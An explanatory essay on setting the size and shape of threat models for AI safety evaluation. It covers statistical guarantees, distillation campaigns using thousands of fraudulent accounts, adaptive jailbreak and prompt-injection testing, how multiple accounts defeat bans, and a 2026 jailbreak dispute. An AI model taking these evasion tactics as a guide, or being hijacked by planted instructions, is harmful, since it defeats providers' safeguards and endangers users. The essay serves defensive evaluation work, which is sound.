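1. Choose a statistical test and collect every distribution that it wouldn't reject, given the data. This collection is a confidence region, and it contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α.
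2. For each direction in which the uncertain values could move, find the worst value at risk at level ε (the threshold that outcomes exceed with probability ε) among all the distributions in the region, or an upper bound on it.
3. Build the convex set that extends exactly that far in every direction.

With probability at least 1 − α over the data, a decision that satisfies the constraint at every point in the set will satisfy it with probability at least 1 − ε. These are the same two probabilities as in the campaign example, with α in place of δ.

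Suppose a provider wants to reserve enough staff time to investigate any attack campaign. A light campaign takes 1 hour and a heavy one takes 101 hours. Of 100 past campaigns, two were heavy. Pearson's chi-squared test, a standard test for counts, doesn't reject any true share of heavy campaigns between about 0.6% and 7.0%, at α = 5%. (The test is only approximate for such small counts.)

For step 2, Bertsimas and colleagues use conditional value at risk as the upper bound. With ε = 5%, this lets the adversary give heavy campaigns up to 20 times their true share. The confidence region ends at 7%, and 20 times that is more than 100%, so the provider has to reserve the full 101 hours. If 20 out of 1,000 campaigns had been heavy, the region would end at about 3.1%, the adversary could raise this to about 61%, and the reserve would be 62 hours. With unlimited data and a true share of 2%, the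 reserve would be 41 hours.

Heavy campaigns make up 2% of both logs, but the shorter log gets a larger reserve because it gives a less certain estimate of the true share. Using the observed share directly would give 41 hours in both cases, but without any finite-sample guarantee. The method can be cautious. If heavy campaigns really make up only 2% of the total, one hour is enough for 98% of campaigns. The other 40 hours come from using conditional value at risk, which also counts how bad the worst cases are.

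### Protection without coverage

These sets can leave out most of the possible outcomes and still keep their guarantee, as the budget set for the haulier's crates did. Bertsimas and colleagues explain that this is possible because a linear constraint depends on the uncertain values only through one weighted sum. The set therefore only has to include values that bring that sum up to its value at risk. An outcome can lie outside the set in a direction that doesn't affect the constraint or makes it easier to satisfy.

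If ten independent quantities each follow a standard normal distribution, any weighted sum of them is also normally distributed and exceeds its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time. A single linear constraint that holds everywhere in a ball of radius 1.645 therefore holds with at least 95% probability. The ball itself contains only 1.2% of outcomes, because the ten deviations combined are nearly always larger than its radius. A ball containing 95% of outcomes would need a radius of 4.28, which would make the safety margin 2.6 times as large as the constraint needs for a 95% guarantee.

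Wang, Van Parys and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, go further and train the set to produce good decisions. They adjust its centre and shape to lower a mix of average and worst-case costs, while keeping the conditional value at risk of violations below a threshold.

In one test, a vendor has to order two products before knowing the demand. Wang and colleagues trained sets on 600 examples, used another 400 to set the size so that costs exceeded the promised maximum about 10% of the time, and measured the results on 1,000 more. A set fitted only to the demand data covered most outcomes. The set trained for decisions was smaller and concentrated on the low levels of demand that would hurt the vendor. The actual demand fell outside this smaller set in two of the three cases they illustrate, but using the set led to lower costs both on average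 and in the worst tenth of cases. With methods that predicted a single level of demand instead of a set, costs exceeded the promised maximum 27% or 38% of the time, depending on the version.

Part of the advantage comes from dividing risk unevenly between limits. In a simpler example, two limits must both hold with 90% probability, and a margin of safety on one costs four times as much as on the other. A set fitted only to the data gives each limit the same chance of failure, about 5.1%. The best set allows an 8.5% chance on the costlier limit and 1.7% on the other, which lowers the cost of the margins by 6.6%. When there is one linear limit, the data follow a bell curve and only worst-case cost matters, there is no risk to divide, and Wang and colleagues prove that the ordinary set is already the best of its kind.

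They can also guarantee the result when the same data determine both the size and the shape, but the requirement is steep. If the shape has q adjustable parameters, their bound asks for

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\tau^2}\left[(q+1)\ln\Big(1+\frac{16Lw}{\tau}\Big)+\ln\frac{2}{\beta}\right]$$

where τ is the sampling error to allow for, as a share of the constraint measure's range, 1 − β is the confidence, w limits how large the parameters can be, and L is how fast the measure changes with them. With ten parameters, τ = 0.1, Lw = 1 and 95% confidence, this is about 12,000 data points. The bound has to hold for every shape the training could have produced, whereas a limit for one fixed shape needs only 59.

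Safety evaluators can rarely use sets that leave out most outcomes. The results of Bertsimas and colleagues require a constraint that is linear, or at least concave, in the uncertain values, so that mixing two harmful cases always produces another harmful one. Attacks can easily violate this condition. Suppose an attacker succeeds after 100 attempts at either of two requests. A campaign of 100 attempts at one request succeeds, but an equal mix of the two campaigns makes only 50 attempts at each request and fails. For such a system, withstanding a small set of campaigns is little evidence of withstanding the others, so the set has to cover most campaigns.

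An evaluator can also directly bound how often attacks succeed, without choosing a shape for the threat set. If the provider replays the 59 logged campaigns against its new model and none succeeds, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such campaigns would succeed. This bound applies only to that model and to attackers who would act the same way against it.

### How large a Wasserstein ball has to be

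For image classifiers, the radius of a Wasserstein ball has so far stood for the attacker's budget, but it can also stand for sampling error. A test set is a sample of the images the classifier will be given, so the true distribution lies some distance from it. If the ball around the sample is large enough to contain the true distribution, the true result is no worse than the worst result in the ball.

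Bai and colleagues use known results on how fast this distance shrinks. For N images with D pixel values each,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_p(\hat P_N,P)\big]\le K N^{-1/D}$$

where P is the true distribution, the P with a hat is the sample, and K is a constant that depends on p and D. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, so D is 3,072. The factor is

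$$50{,}000^{-1/3072}\approx 0.9965$$

So the bound for 50,000 images is only 0.35% lower than the bound for a single image. Halving the bound would take 2^3072 times as many images, a number with 925 digits. With ten dimensions instead of 3,072, 50,000 data points would reduce the bound by about two thirds.

The cause is the amount of space the data have to fill. About ten points are enough to put every value on a line within a tenth of the range of a data point, but a square takes a hundred and a cube a thousand. In 3,072 dimensions, almost every new image is far from all the images in the sample. A ball that contains the true distribution must therefore be so large that it also contains distributions that look little like real photographs, and we learn almost nothing about the classifier from its worst case.

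As with other uncertainty sets, though, the ball doesn't need to contain the truth. It only needs a worst-case average loss at least as high as the true average loss. For one fixed classifier, the average loss on N new images typically differs from the true average by about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss between images. This error doesn't depend on the number of pixels. A small radius r raises the worst-case average loss by about r times the classifier's sensitivity, g, so a radius of

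$$r\approx\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{g\sqrt N}$$

is enough to cover the sampling error with about 95% confidence. If σ and g are both 1, this is 0.007 for 50,000 images. Quadrupling the number of images halves it.

Bai and colleagues cite a proof by Gao that makes such a dimension-free estimate rigorous. The proof mainly assumes that the loss is Lipschitz (it changes at most in proportion to the change in the image) and that the distribution has light tails (extreme inputs are very rare). Wang and colleagues likewise note that a radius chosen to cover the true distribution depends on the dimension, while one that uses the Lipschitz property of the objective does not.

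Pixel values lie in a fixed range, so images satisfy the light-tail assumption. Cross-entropy can satisfy the Lipschitz assumption, but an error count can't, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when an image crosses the classifier's boundary. A guarantee about loss therefore doesn't apply directly to robust accuracy.

For a classifier that is already trained, there is a simpler way to avoid the problem. Its results under a per-input cap or a shared budget depend only on the break distance of each image, which is a single number however many pixels the image has. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Bao and colleagues also rely on, limits how far the observed distribution of any such number can be from the true one. With 95% confidence, the largest gap at any point is at most

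$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2N}}$$

With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the margin of error on the error rate is 1.4 percentage points. This margin holds for all caps simultaneously, so an evaluator can choose the cap after seeing the results without losing the guarantee. To get a range for any shared budget, the evaluator can shift the whole curve of error rates up and down by 1.4 points and repeat the knapsack calculation for each shifted curve.

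The inequality assumes that the break distances are exact and that the test images were not used in training. In practice, weak attacks cause much more error than the size of the test set does, as shown by the drop in measured accuracy under Le and colleagues' stronger attack.

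## Whether the guarantee holds against an attacker who adapts

Suppose the provider with 59 logged attack campaigns has set its limit at 4,200 attempts, and its new model withstands every campaign up to that size. The provider announces, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of future campaigns will fail. This claim combines two inequalities:

$$P(\text{campaign fails})\ \ge\ P(\text{campaign is in }U)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

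where U is the set of campaigns within the limit and ε is 5%. The first inequality needs only the test result. If every campaign in U fails, then campaigns fail at least as often as they fall in U, and Hong and colleagues prove this in one line for any uncertainty set. The second inequality comes from the log and needs four premises:

1. Future campaigns come from the same distribution as the logged ones.
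2. The logged campaigns are independent, and none are missing.
3. The provider fixed the shape of the limit before using the log to set its size.
4. Attackers don't respond to the defence or to the published limit.

### One attacker with many accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which rival AI developers used Claude's answers to train their own models. The rivals wanted Claude's abilities rather than harmful answers, but their campaigns show how misleading a log can be, since they spread more than 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

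A provider that treated each account as one record would have 24,000 records, averaging about 670 exchanges each. But only three organisations were behind the accounts, and even the smallest campaign involved more than 150,000 exchanges. With three independent records, the provider could be only 14% confident that the largest campaign covers 95% of future campaigns.

Milder duplication also lowers the provider's confidence. If the 59 logged campaigns came from 20 people who each ran nearly the same campaign about three times, that confidence would be 64% instead of 95%.

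The provider can try to group accounts by attacker, as Anthropic did using network addresses and request metadata. Attackers deliberately make this difficult. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customer requests.

### Attacks missing from the log

Some campaigns never enter the log because nobody notices them. If a share u of all campaigns goes unnoticed, and all of those could exceed the limit, the provider can only count on covering a share

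$$(1-u)(1-\varepsilon)$$

of all campaigns. With u at 3%, the limit would have to cover about 97.9% of the detectable campaigns to reach 95% overall, which takes 144 logged campaigns instead of 59. If u is above 5%, no log is long enough. The log can't reveal u either, so the provider would need another source, such as staff who run secret test campaigns to see how many the detectors catch.

Published cases are even less representative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers only the most notable and novel operations that the company found and disrupted over about eight months. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse". Such a collection can show what attackers try, but it can't support a statement about 95% of attackers.

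Disruption also shortens the campaigns that do enter the log. If the provider bans an attacker after 800 attempts, it records 800, even if the attacker would have continued to 8,000. So a provider that catches attackers earlier will log smaller campaigns and, if it follows the calibration procedure, test its next model against a weaker attacker.

### When the old log describes the old system

A new model can attract different attackers. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, a distillation case, involved its more capable Fable and Mythos models. A limit based on the report's cases would mostly reflect people who attacked weaker models.

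Attackers can also switch targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the three distillation campaigns, the developer running the campaign redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider that logs one campaign a day would need about two months to collect 59 campaigns against a new model.

A shape fixed in advance can still fail when attackers adapt. Suppose the provider's old system blocked an account after 50 attempts at the same request, so attackers spread their attempts over many requests. Even if the provider chose the shape from one half of the log and the size from the other, both halves would contain the same even spread, and a per-request cap would seem to fit well. But if the provider removes the block that caused this spread, or attackers get around it with extra accounts, attackers can concentrate their attempts on one request.

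### Chance and choice

Hong and colleagues limit their method to uncertainty that is "stochastic", meaning it follows a probability distribution. The adversary in robust optimization is then usually a way to handle chance. A haulier may imagine someone choosing the worst possible crate weights, but the way the haulier loads the lorry doesn't make any crate heavier. An attacker targeting an AI system, however, can study the defence and adapt to it.

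Suppose the provider calibrates both a per-request cap and a shared budget to cover 95% of campaigns, at a confidence level that accounts for trying two shapes. The model withstands every campaign within the cap, but some campaigns within the shared budget succeed. If campaigns arose by chance, the provider could safely rely on the cap, because the successful campaigns would all be among the 5% outside it. But an attacker who learns of the results can exceed the cap by concentrating effort on a few requests. If every attacker does this, all campaigns could succeed, even though the provider made no statistical error.

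The loss is smaller if only some attackers respond. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions (the share of probability that moves) is v, coverage falls by at most v:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{campaign is in }U)\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon-v$$

If 30% of campaigns change, the guaranteed coverage drops from 95% to 65%. Actual coverage drops that far only if all the changed campaigns leave the set.

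Publishing the limit could deter attackers or make them more persistent. Someone who would have given up after 3,000 attempts might not start after reading that the model withstands 4,200, or might plan for 5,000. The provider can't tell from the old log which is more likely, because every campaign in it took place before publication.

### Defences fitted to one threat model

Developers also respond to threat models, by training systems to withstand the attacks in a standard test. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied what happens when the attacker then changes method. One of their two limits on the attacker capped the change to each pixel, and the other capped the total change across all pixels in an image.

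A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against the per-pixel cap was 71.0% accurate under that cap, but only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose either limit for each picture. Training against both limits raised accuracy against this attacker to 61.1%, about 10 points below the first classifier's accuracy under the per-pixel cap alone.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical model, where each input has one strong feature that usually indicates the right answer and many weak features that each favour it slightly. An attacker can overturn the weak features by changing every feature a little, or the strong one by changing it a lot. A classifier therefore resists one attack by relying on features that the other can overturn. No classifier has a higher average accuracy across the two attacks than one that always gives the same answer. Real images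 need not fit this model, but the experiments showed a similar, less extreme trade-off.

Combining attack methods can weaken a defence that does fairly well against each one alone. Another classifier, trained against both changes within the per-pixel cap and small rotations and shifts, was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one method for each picture. Its accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

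Classifiers still commonly specialise in one threat model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers under four measures of change. The one that ranked first under the per-pixel cap ranked between 13th and 16th under the other three. With changes of the standard test sizes, its accuracy was 66.5% under the per-pixel cap and 7.8% under a budget shared by all the pixels. A classifier trained for the shared budget had an accuracy of 35.5% under the per-pixel cap and 51.7% under that budget. On ImageNet, however, three of the ten classifiers ranked near the top under all four measures, so a classifier can do well under one threat model without doing badly under the others.

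### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A fixed test, such as replaying the 59 logged campaigns against a new model, uses attacks written without access to the defence under test. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models with adaptive attacks and got success rates above 90% against most of them. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero.

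*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar gap for a single model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted older prompt injection attacks much better than its predecessor did, and the strongest older attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They measured success on tasks they hadn't used to develop the attacks, so the increase doesn't come from tailoring attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

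Results from 2026 also show adaptive attacks succeeding more often than fixed ones, but the size of the gap is less certain. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an undefended model and seven defences, and recorded the success rates of the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack against each. On a small Qwen model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. But the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so part of the increase may come from easier targets.

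Their own defence kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. So adaptive attacks don't defeat every defence, although a later attacker may find a stronger attack than those six.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested much stronger models with 7,826 harmful requests. The fixed attacks applied six templates to each request, and the adaptive one searched for a successful wording by using the model's replies:

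| Model | Fixed templates, per attempt | Adaptive search, per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 8.8% |

The columns use different units, which exaggerates the gap. But even if every successful template attack had been on a different request, the templates would have broken only 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of requests to Fable 5. Some of the remaining difference may be because a search can make more than six attempts at a request.

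Franco's results also show why a fixed test of one model may not apply to its successor. Rewording each request once to make it more persuasive, without using any feedback, succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1. (Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.)

Some evaluators now require adaptive testing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only from attackers who know the defence they face, and identifies the one defence that its researchers lacked the resources to test adaptively.

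### Recalibrating as attacks change

A provider can answer some of these objections by updating its limit regularly. This works well if attacks change slowly for reasons unrelated to the defence. But if attackers are adapting to the defence, each update may lead them to change their attacks again.

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study whether this process can settle at an equilibrium, where the system is the best response to the data that its own deployment produces. Their key quantity, L, limits how much the data distribution can change, in total variation distance, for a given change in the system.

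If L is below 1, a guarantee at equilibrium is possible but takes more data, by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}$$

The number of records needed grows by a factor of 4 when L = 0.5 and 100 when L = 0.9, so a provider that needed 1,000 records without feedback would need roughly 4,000 or 100,000. If the system is close to equilibrium but not at it, coverage falls by at most L times the remaining distance.

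When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every possible environment from finite data unless it sometimes gives a useless answer that includes every outcome. Suppose a provider predicts what share of campaigns will be heavy and adjusts its defences accordingly. The true share might always end up slightly above the prediction, or always slightly below it. The data from any single round look almost the same in both cases, but repeated updates drive the share towards 100% in the first and towards zero in the second. A provider that can't tell which case it is in has to allow for both.

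L is larger when attackers can change their behaviour easily. In one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's examples, L is inversely proportional to the effort manipulation takes. Rewording a prompt takes very little effort, so L could be high for jailbreaks, but a provider would have to measure it. The impossibility result covers the worst environment with a given L, so a particular provider might still do better. But the positive result describes a system that has stabilised, and the system may never stabilise if the provider releases a new model every few months.

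### Planning for the attacker's response

Another reply is to include the attacker's possible responses in the calibration. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, do this in three steps:

1. List the ways that people might change their behaviour in response to the system.
2. For each past record, calculate the worst score that any listed response could produce.
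3. Set the limit from these worst scores instead of the original ones.

The limit then holds for every response on the list at once, with the chosen probability. Csillag and colleagues suggest building the list with a game-theoretic model in which people weigh the benefits of a change against its drawbacks. The list can range from no response to the best response for someone who calculates perfectly.

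Suppose attackers can redistribute their attempts among requests but can't increase the total. A calibrated shared budget already protects against this, because the worst case is still the same total and the limit stays at 4,200. A calibrated per-request cap would have to rise from 900 attempts, the largest number in the log, to 4,200, because an attacker could put every attempt into one request.

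The method still requires past and future records to be exchangeable before anyone responds, so duplicate accounts and missing campaigns remain a problem. The list must also include a response close to what attackers actually do, because coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the real response and the nearest listed one. If both responses are deterministic and differ even slightly, that distance is 1 and no coverage is guaranteed. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend adding randomness to the listed responses. They also assume that people change only the data the system uses about them, not the outcome it predicts.

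### What survives

The first of the two inequalities doesn't depend on any of the four premises. If the model withstands every campaign in U, it doesn't matter who runs the campaign, how many accounts they use or whether they have read the test report. An attacker can succeed only by going outside U, either with more than 4,200 attempts or with a kind of attack that U leaves out.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the claim that the model withstands everything in U. Evaluators can sometimes prove such a claim for a small image classifier, but for a language model they usually have only a list of attacks that failed. Because the model's responses are partly random, "withstands" also has to mean that an attacker's success within the limit is very unlikely rather than impossible.

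The second inequality, which supplies the 95%, doesn't hold in general if the attacker adapts. A provider can sometimes enforce the limit instead. If it can stop every campaign at 4,200 attempts, it doesn't need a log to estimate how many would exceed that number. But it has to apply the limit to each attacker rather than each account, because an attacker with 20,000 accounts could make 84 million attempts under a limit of 4,200 per account.

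Without enforcement, the 95% figure can still apply to attackers who repeat familiar attacks without studying the defence, as long as the log represents them fairly. For other attackers, the provider can report what the model withstood, but not how often they will stay within those limits.

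## Which shape fits which deployment

An evaluator can use data on past attacks to set the size of a threat model, but has to work out its shape from what attackers want and what constrains them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued for this approach when most tests of image classifiers allowed only small changes to randomly chosen pictures. They looked for a real product that someone would have to attack with changes too small for people to notice, and found no convincing example. One popular scenario involved subtly altering a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and works every time.

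They also asked whether attackers get to choose their starting point. A spammer who has to deliver one particular message has a single target, so there is no budget to divide, and a per-input cap is identical to a shared budget of the same size. A spammer willing to deliver any advertisement can try many and keep the ones that get through. The shape of the threat model matters only when attackers have this kind of choice.

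### Arguments for a per-input cap

Capped results are easy to compare because every request gets the same allowance, so the score doesn't depend on how cleverly the testers divide their effort. Gilmer and colleagues criticized the usual cap on changes to images but acknowledged that the many papers using it show how much a measurable rule helps later research.

Robustness scores can be comparable and still measure the wrong thing. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for handwritten digits under a per-pixel cap by drawing a randomly angled line across each image. A person could still read the digits, but the classifier made an error after a median of six tries. The lines exceeded the cap, and no real attacker would have had a reason to stay within it.

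Another argument for the cap is that some attackers get only a few tries at each target. A website might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited image, and an agent may read a malicious web page only once. Testing these systems with thousands of attempts per target would exaggerate the danger.

Attackers can often develop an attack on another model, or on their own copy of the same product, and use it on the real target only once it works. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) discusses universal jailbreaks that transfer between different developers' models. A cap on attempts at the target doesn't limit attempts made elsewhere, so the evaluator has to give the attacker a separate budget for those. Attackers can also try many targets in parallel. An attack that works 1% of the time, used once on each of 1,000 targets, succeeds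 about ten times.

Rate limits and bans also restrict repetition. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d. The chance of success before the ban is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

because every attempt ends in success, a ban or another try. If p is 1% and d is 10%, an attacker with one account succeeds only 9% of the time, compared with 63% for an attacker who can make 100 attempts without any risk of a ban.

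With ten accounts that the provider can't link, the attacker's chance of success rises from 9% to 62%. Sending many attempts at once also helps the attacker if the provider takes time to review them. Because a ban applies to the whole account, it works like a budget of uncertain size shared by all the account's requests, not a cap on each request.

### Arguments for letting attackers concentrate

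The main argument for a shared budget is that attackers choose their goals. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of people who are banned from a building and want to get any one member past its face-recognition cameras. They would send whoever had the most convincing disguise, so the average detection rate across the group would understate the risk.

For some harms, a single successful attack does most of the damage. If a model reveals a company's secret key once, the key is compromised even if the model refused the same request 999 times.

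However, this standard can treat a narrow weakness as a general failure. The result also depends heavily on the size of the test, because a small test can easily miss a rare request that the model fails on. The same model could pass a test with 100 requests and fail one with 2,000.

Judge errors also build up across requests, as they do across repeated attempts. Franco counted an apparent jailbreak only if a majority of three judge models confirmed it. If each judge had a false-positive rate of 0.2% and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 requests would be 86% with one judge and about 1% with a majority of three. Real judges often misread the same responses, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

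A shared budget may also assume knowledge that attackers lack. Gilmer and colleagues quote earlier security researchers who warned that giving the attacker unrealistic information can make a threat model "overly pessimistic". An attacker who doesn't know where the weak spots are gains much less from being able to concentrate the budget. But this ignorance may not last, because once one person finds and publishes a weak spot, everyone else can use it without searching.

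### Four deployments

A shared budget is the natural choice for modelling a fraudster who uses a language model to write scam messages. Each message that reaches a new victim does about as much harm as the last, so total harm grows in proportion to the number of successes. The fraudster is limited by money, accounts and the risk of detection, all of which apply to the whole campaign.

The usual attack success rate isn't a good measure here, because it counts each request once even if the attacker can use it repeatedly. If repeated successes count, a campaign of B attempts produces up to

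$$B\times\max_i p_i$$

successes on average. In the earlier example with ten requests, System A fulfilled each request 5% of the time and System B fulfilled only one of them, 40% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the fraudster gets about 50 successes from System A and 400 from System B, even though System B looks far safer by ASR@100.

Repetition also makes a campaign easier to notice. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But a provider couldn't ban people after a single flag, because someone with 100 innocent conversations would have a 63% chance of getting at least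 one if false flags were independent. The provider has to wait for a pattern, and the attacker can keep going until then. A reasonable attempt budget is the number of attempts a campaign usually makes before detection.

Help with a biological weapon is different because the harm may be close to zero until the attacker completes every step, and then catastrophic. A single answer is rarely enough. The attacker's main limits are expertise, materials and the risk of being caught, and attempts may take little effort by comparison. Some attackers are also likely to persist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

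A shared budget fits here too, but success has to mean completing the whole task. The attacker then concentrates on the hardest step instead of the easiest. Suppose a task has five steps. The model gives usable help with four of them on 20% of attempts and with the fifth on 1%. With a cap of 20 attempts per step, the attacker completes the task 17% of the time. With 100 attempts to divide freely, an attacker who moves on as soon as each step succeeds completes it 55% of the time. (This assumes that the attacker can recognise a correct answer, which a novice often can't.)

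A universal jailbreak would make all five steps easy at once. Anthropic similarly argues that when a cyberattack's harm depends on several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is therefore more informative than the average success rate on single questions. FAR.AI estimates this effort in dollars, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates it in expert hours.

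When an attacker hides instructions on a web page, each agent that reads the page is a new target. Harm adds up across victims, but a hijacked agent that can make payments can do more harm than one that can only summarise text. The attacker usually gets one attempt per visit, but can rehearse beforehand on their own copy of the agent.

The evaluation should therefore have two stages. The attacker first develops an attack within a shared budget, then gets one attempt at each of many tasks it hasn't seen. A low success rate in the second stage can still be serious. If the attack works on 0.2% of visits and 100,000 agents read the page, it will hijack about 200 of them. If the attacker is targeting one company whose agent returns to the page every day, the evaluator should allow more attempts at the same target.

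Some protection can come from outside the model. For hidden voice commands to home devices, Gilmer and colleagues mention a proposal that the device notify its owner whenever it receives a command. An agent that asks for confirmation before a payment works similarly. If the real product has these safeguards, the test should include them, since they change what a successful attack can do.

For an image filter on a social media site, the right shape depends on whether the attacker needs a particular picture. Someone who wants to humiliate a specific person has to upload recognisable images of that person. The first image that gets through may cause most of the harm, because other people can copy it. A cap on the number of uploads per image makes sense if the site bans accounts quickly. If the filter were as weak as the digit classifier that failed after a median of six tries, and the site banned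 each account after one blocked upload, the attacker would need about six accounts for an even chance of getting a given image through.

Someone who just wants to post anything objectionable can choose from a large collection of images, with one budget of uploads shared across them, and may not need to alter any. If the filter misses 1% of prohibited pictures, at least one of 100 different uploads has a 63% chance of getting through. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack" and note that many defences against small changes make it easier, because they increase errors on unaltered images. Neither attacker has to keep the changes small, so the evaluation should allow any change that leaves the prohibited content recognisable.

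### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a widely used model went offline because of a dispute about one jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials two days later about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials.

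On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that the controls ended less than three weeks later. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

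Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described it as a narrow potential jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The administration considered the models a national security threat. An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't match Mythos's capability, and a source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

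An average success rate could hardly have detected this weakness, because one more fulfilled request makes little difference among several hundred. For an attacker who wanted exactly that behaviour, though, the safeguard had failed. Whether the failure was serious depends on what the attacker gained. We can add this to the shared-budget calculation by giving each request a weight h, the harm that success would allow beyond what the attacker could already do with other tools:

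$$\max_{k_1,\dots,k_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\left[1-(1-p_i)^{k_i}\right]\qquad\text{with}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i\le B$$

If h is zero for a request, fulfilling it adds no harm even if it succeeds every time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives evidence that h was small. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

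Outside experts mostly supported this assessment. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, to review Amazon's findings, and she considered the behaviour vital for people who defend software (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). About 100 security professionals signed a letter calling for an end to the controls. But the government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't check whether officials had seen anything worse.

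A narrow bypass can also be a sign of broader ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. The count shows progress but doesn't measure how harmful any of the 11 were. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) adds that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless said that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true if the institute's jailbreak didn't work on a wide enough range of requests to count as universal.

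Moussouris had written that the narrow weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. A developer that responded this way to every narrow weakness could end up with a model that refuses a lot of useful work.

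On the public evidence, Amazon's finding showed a gap in the safeguards but not a general failure. An evaluation that looked only for the request where the safeguards were weakest would not have distinguished the two.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores for four properties:

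- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

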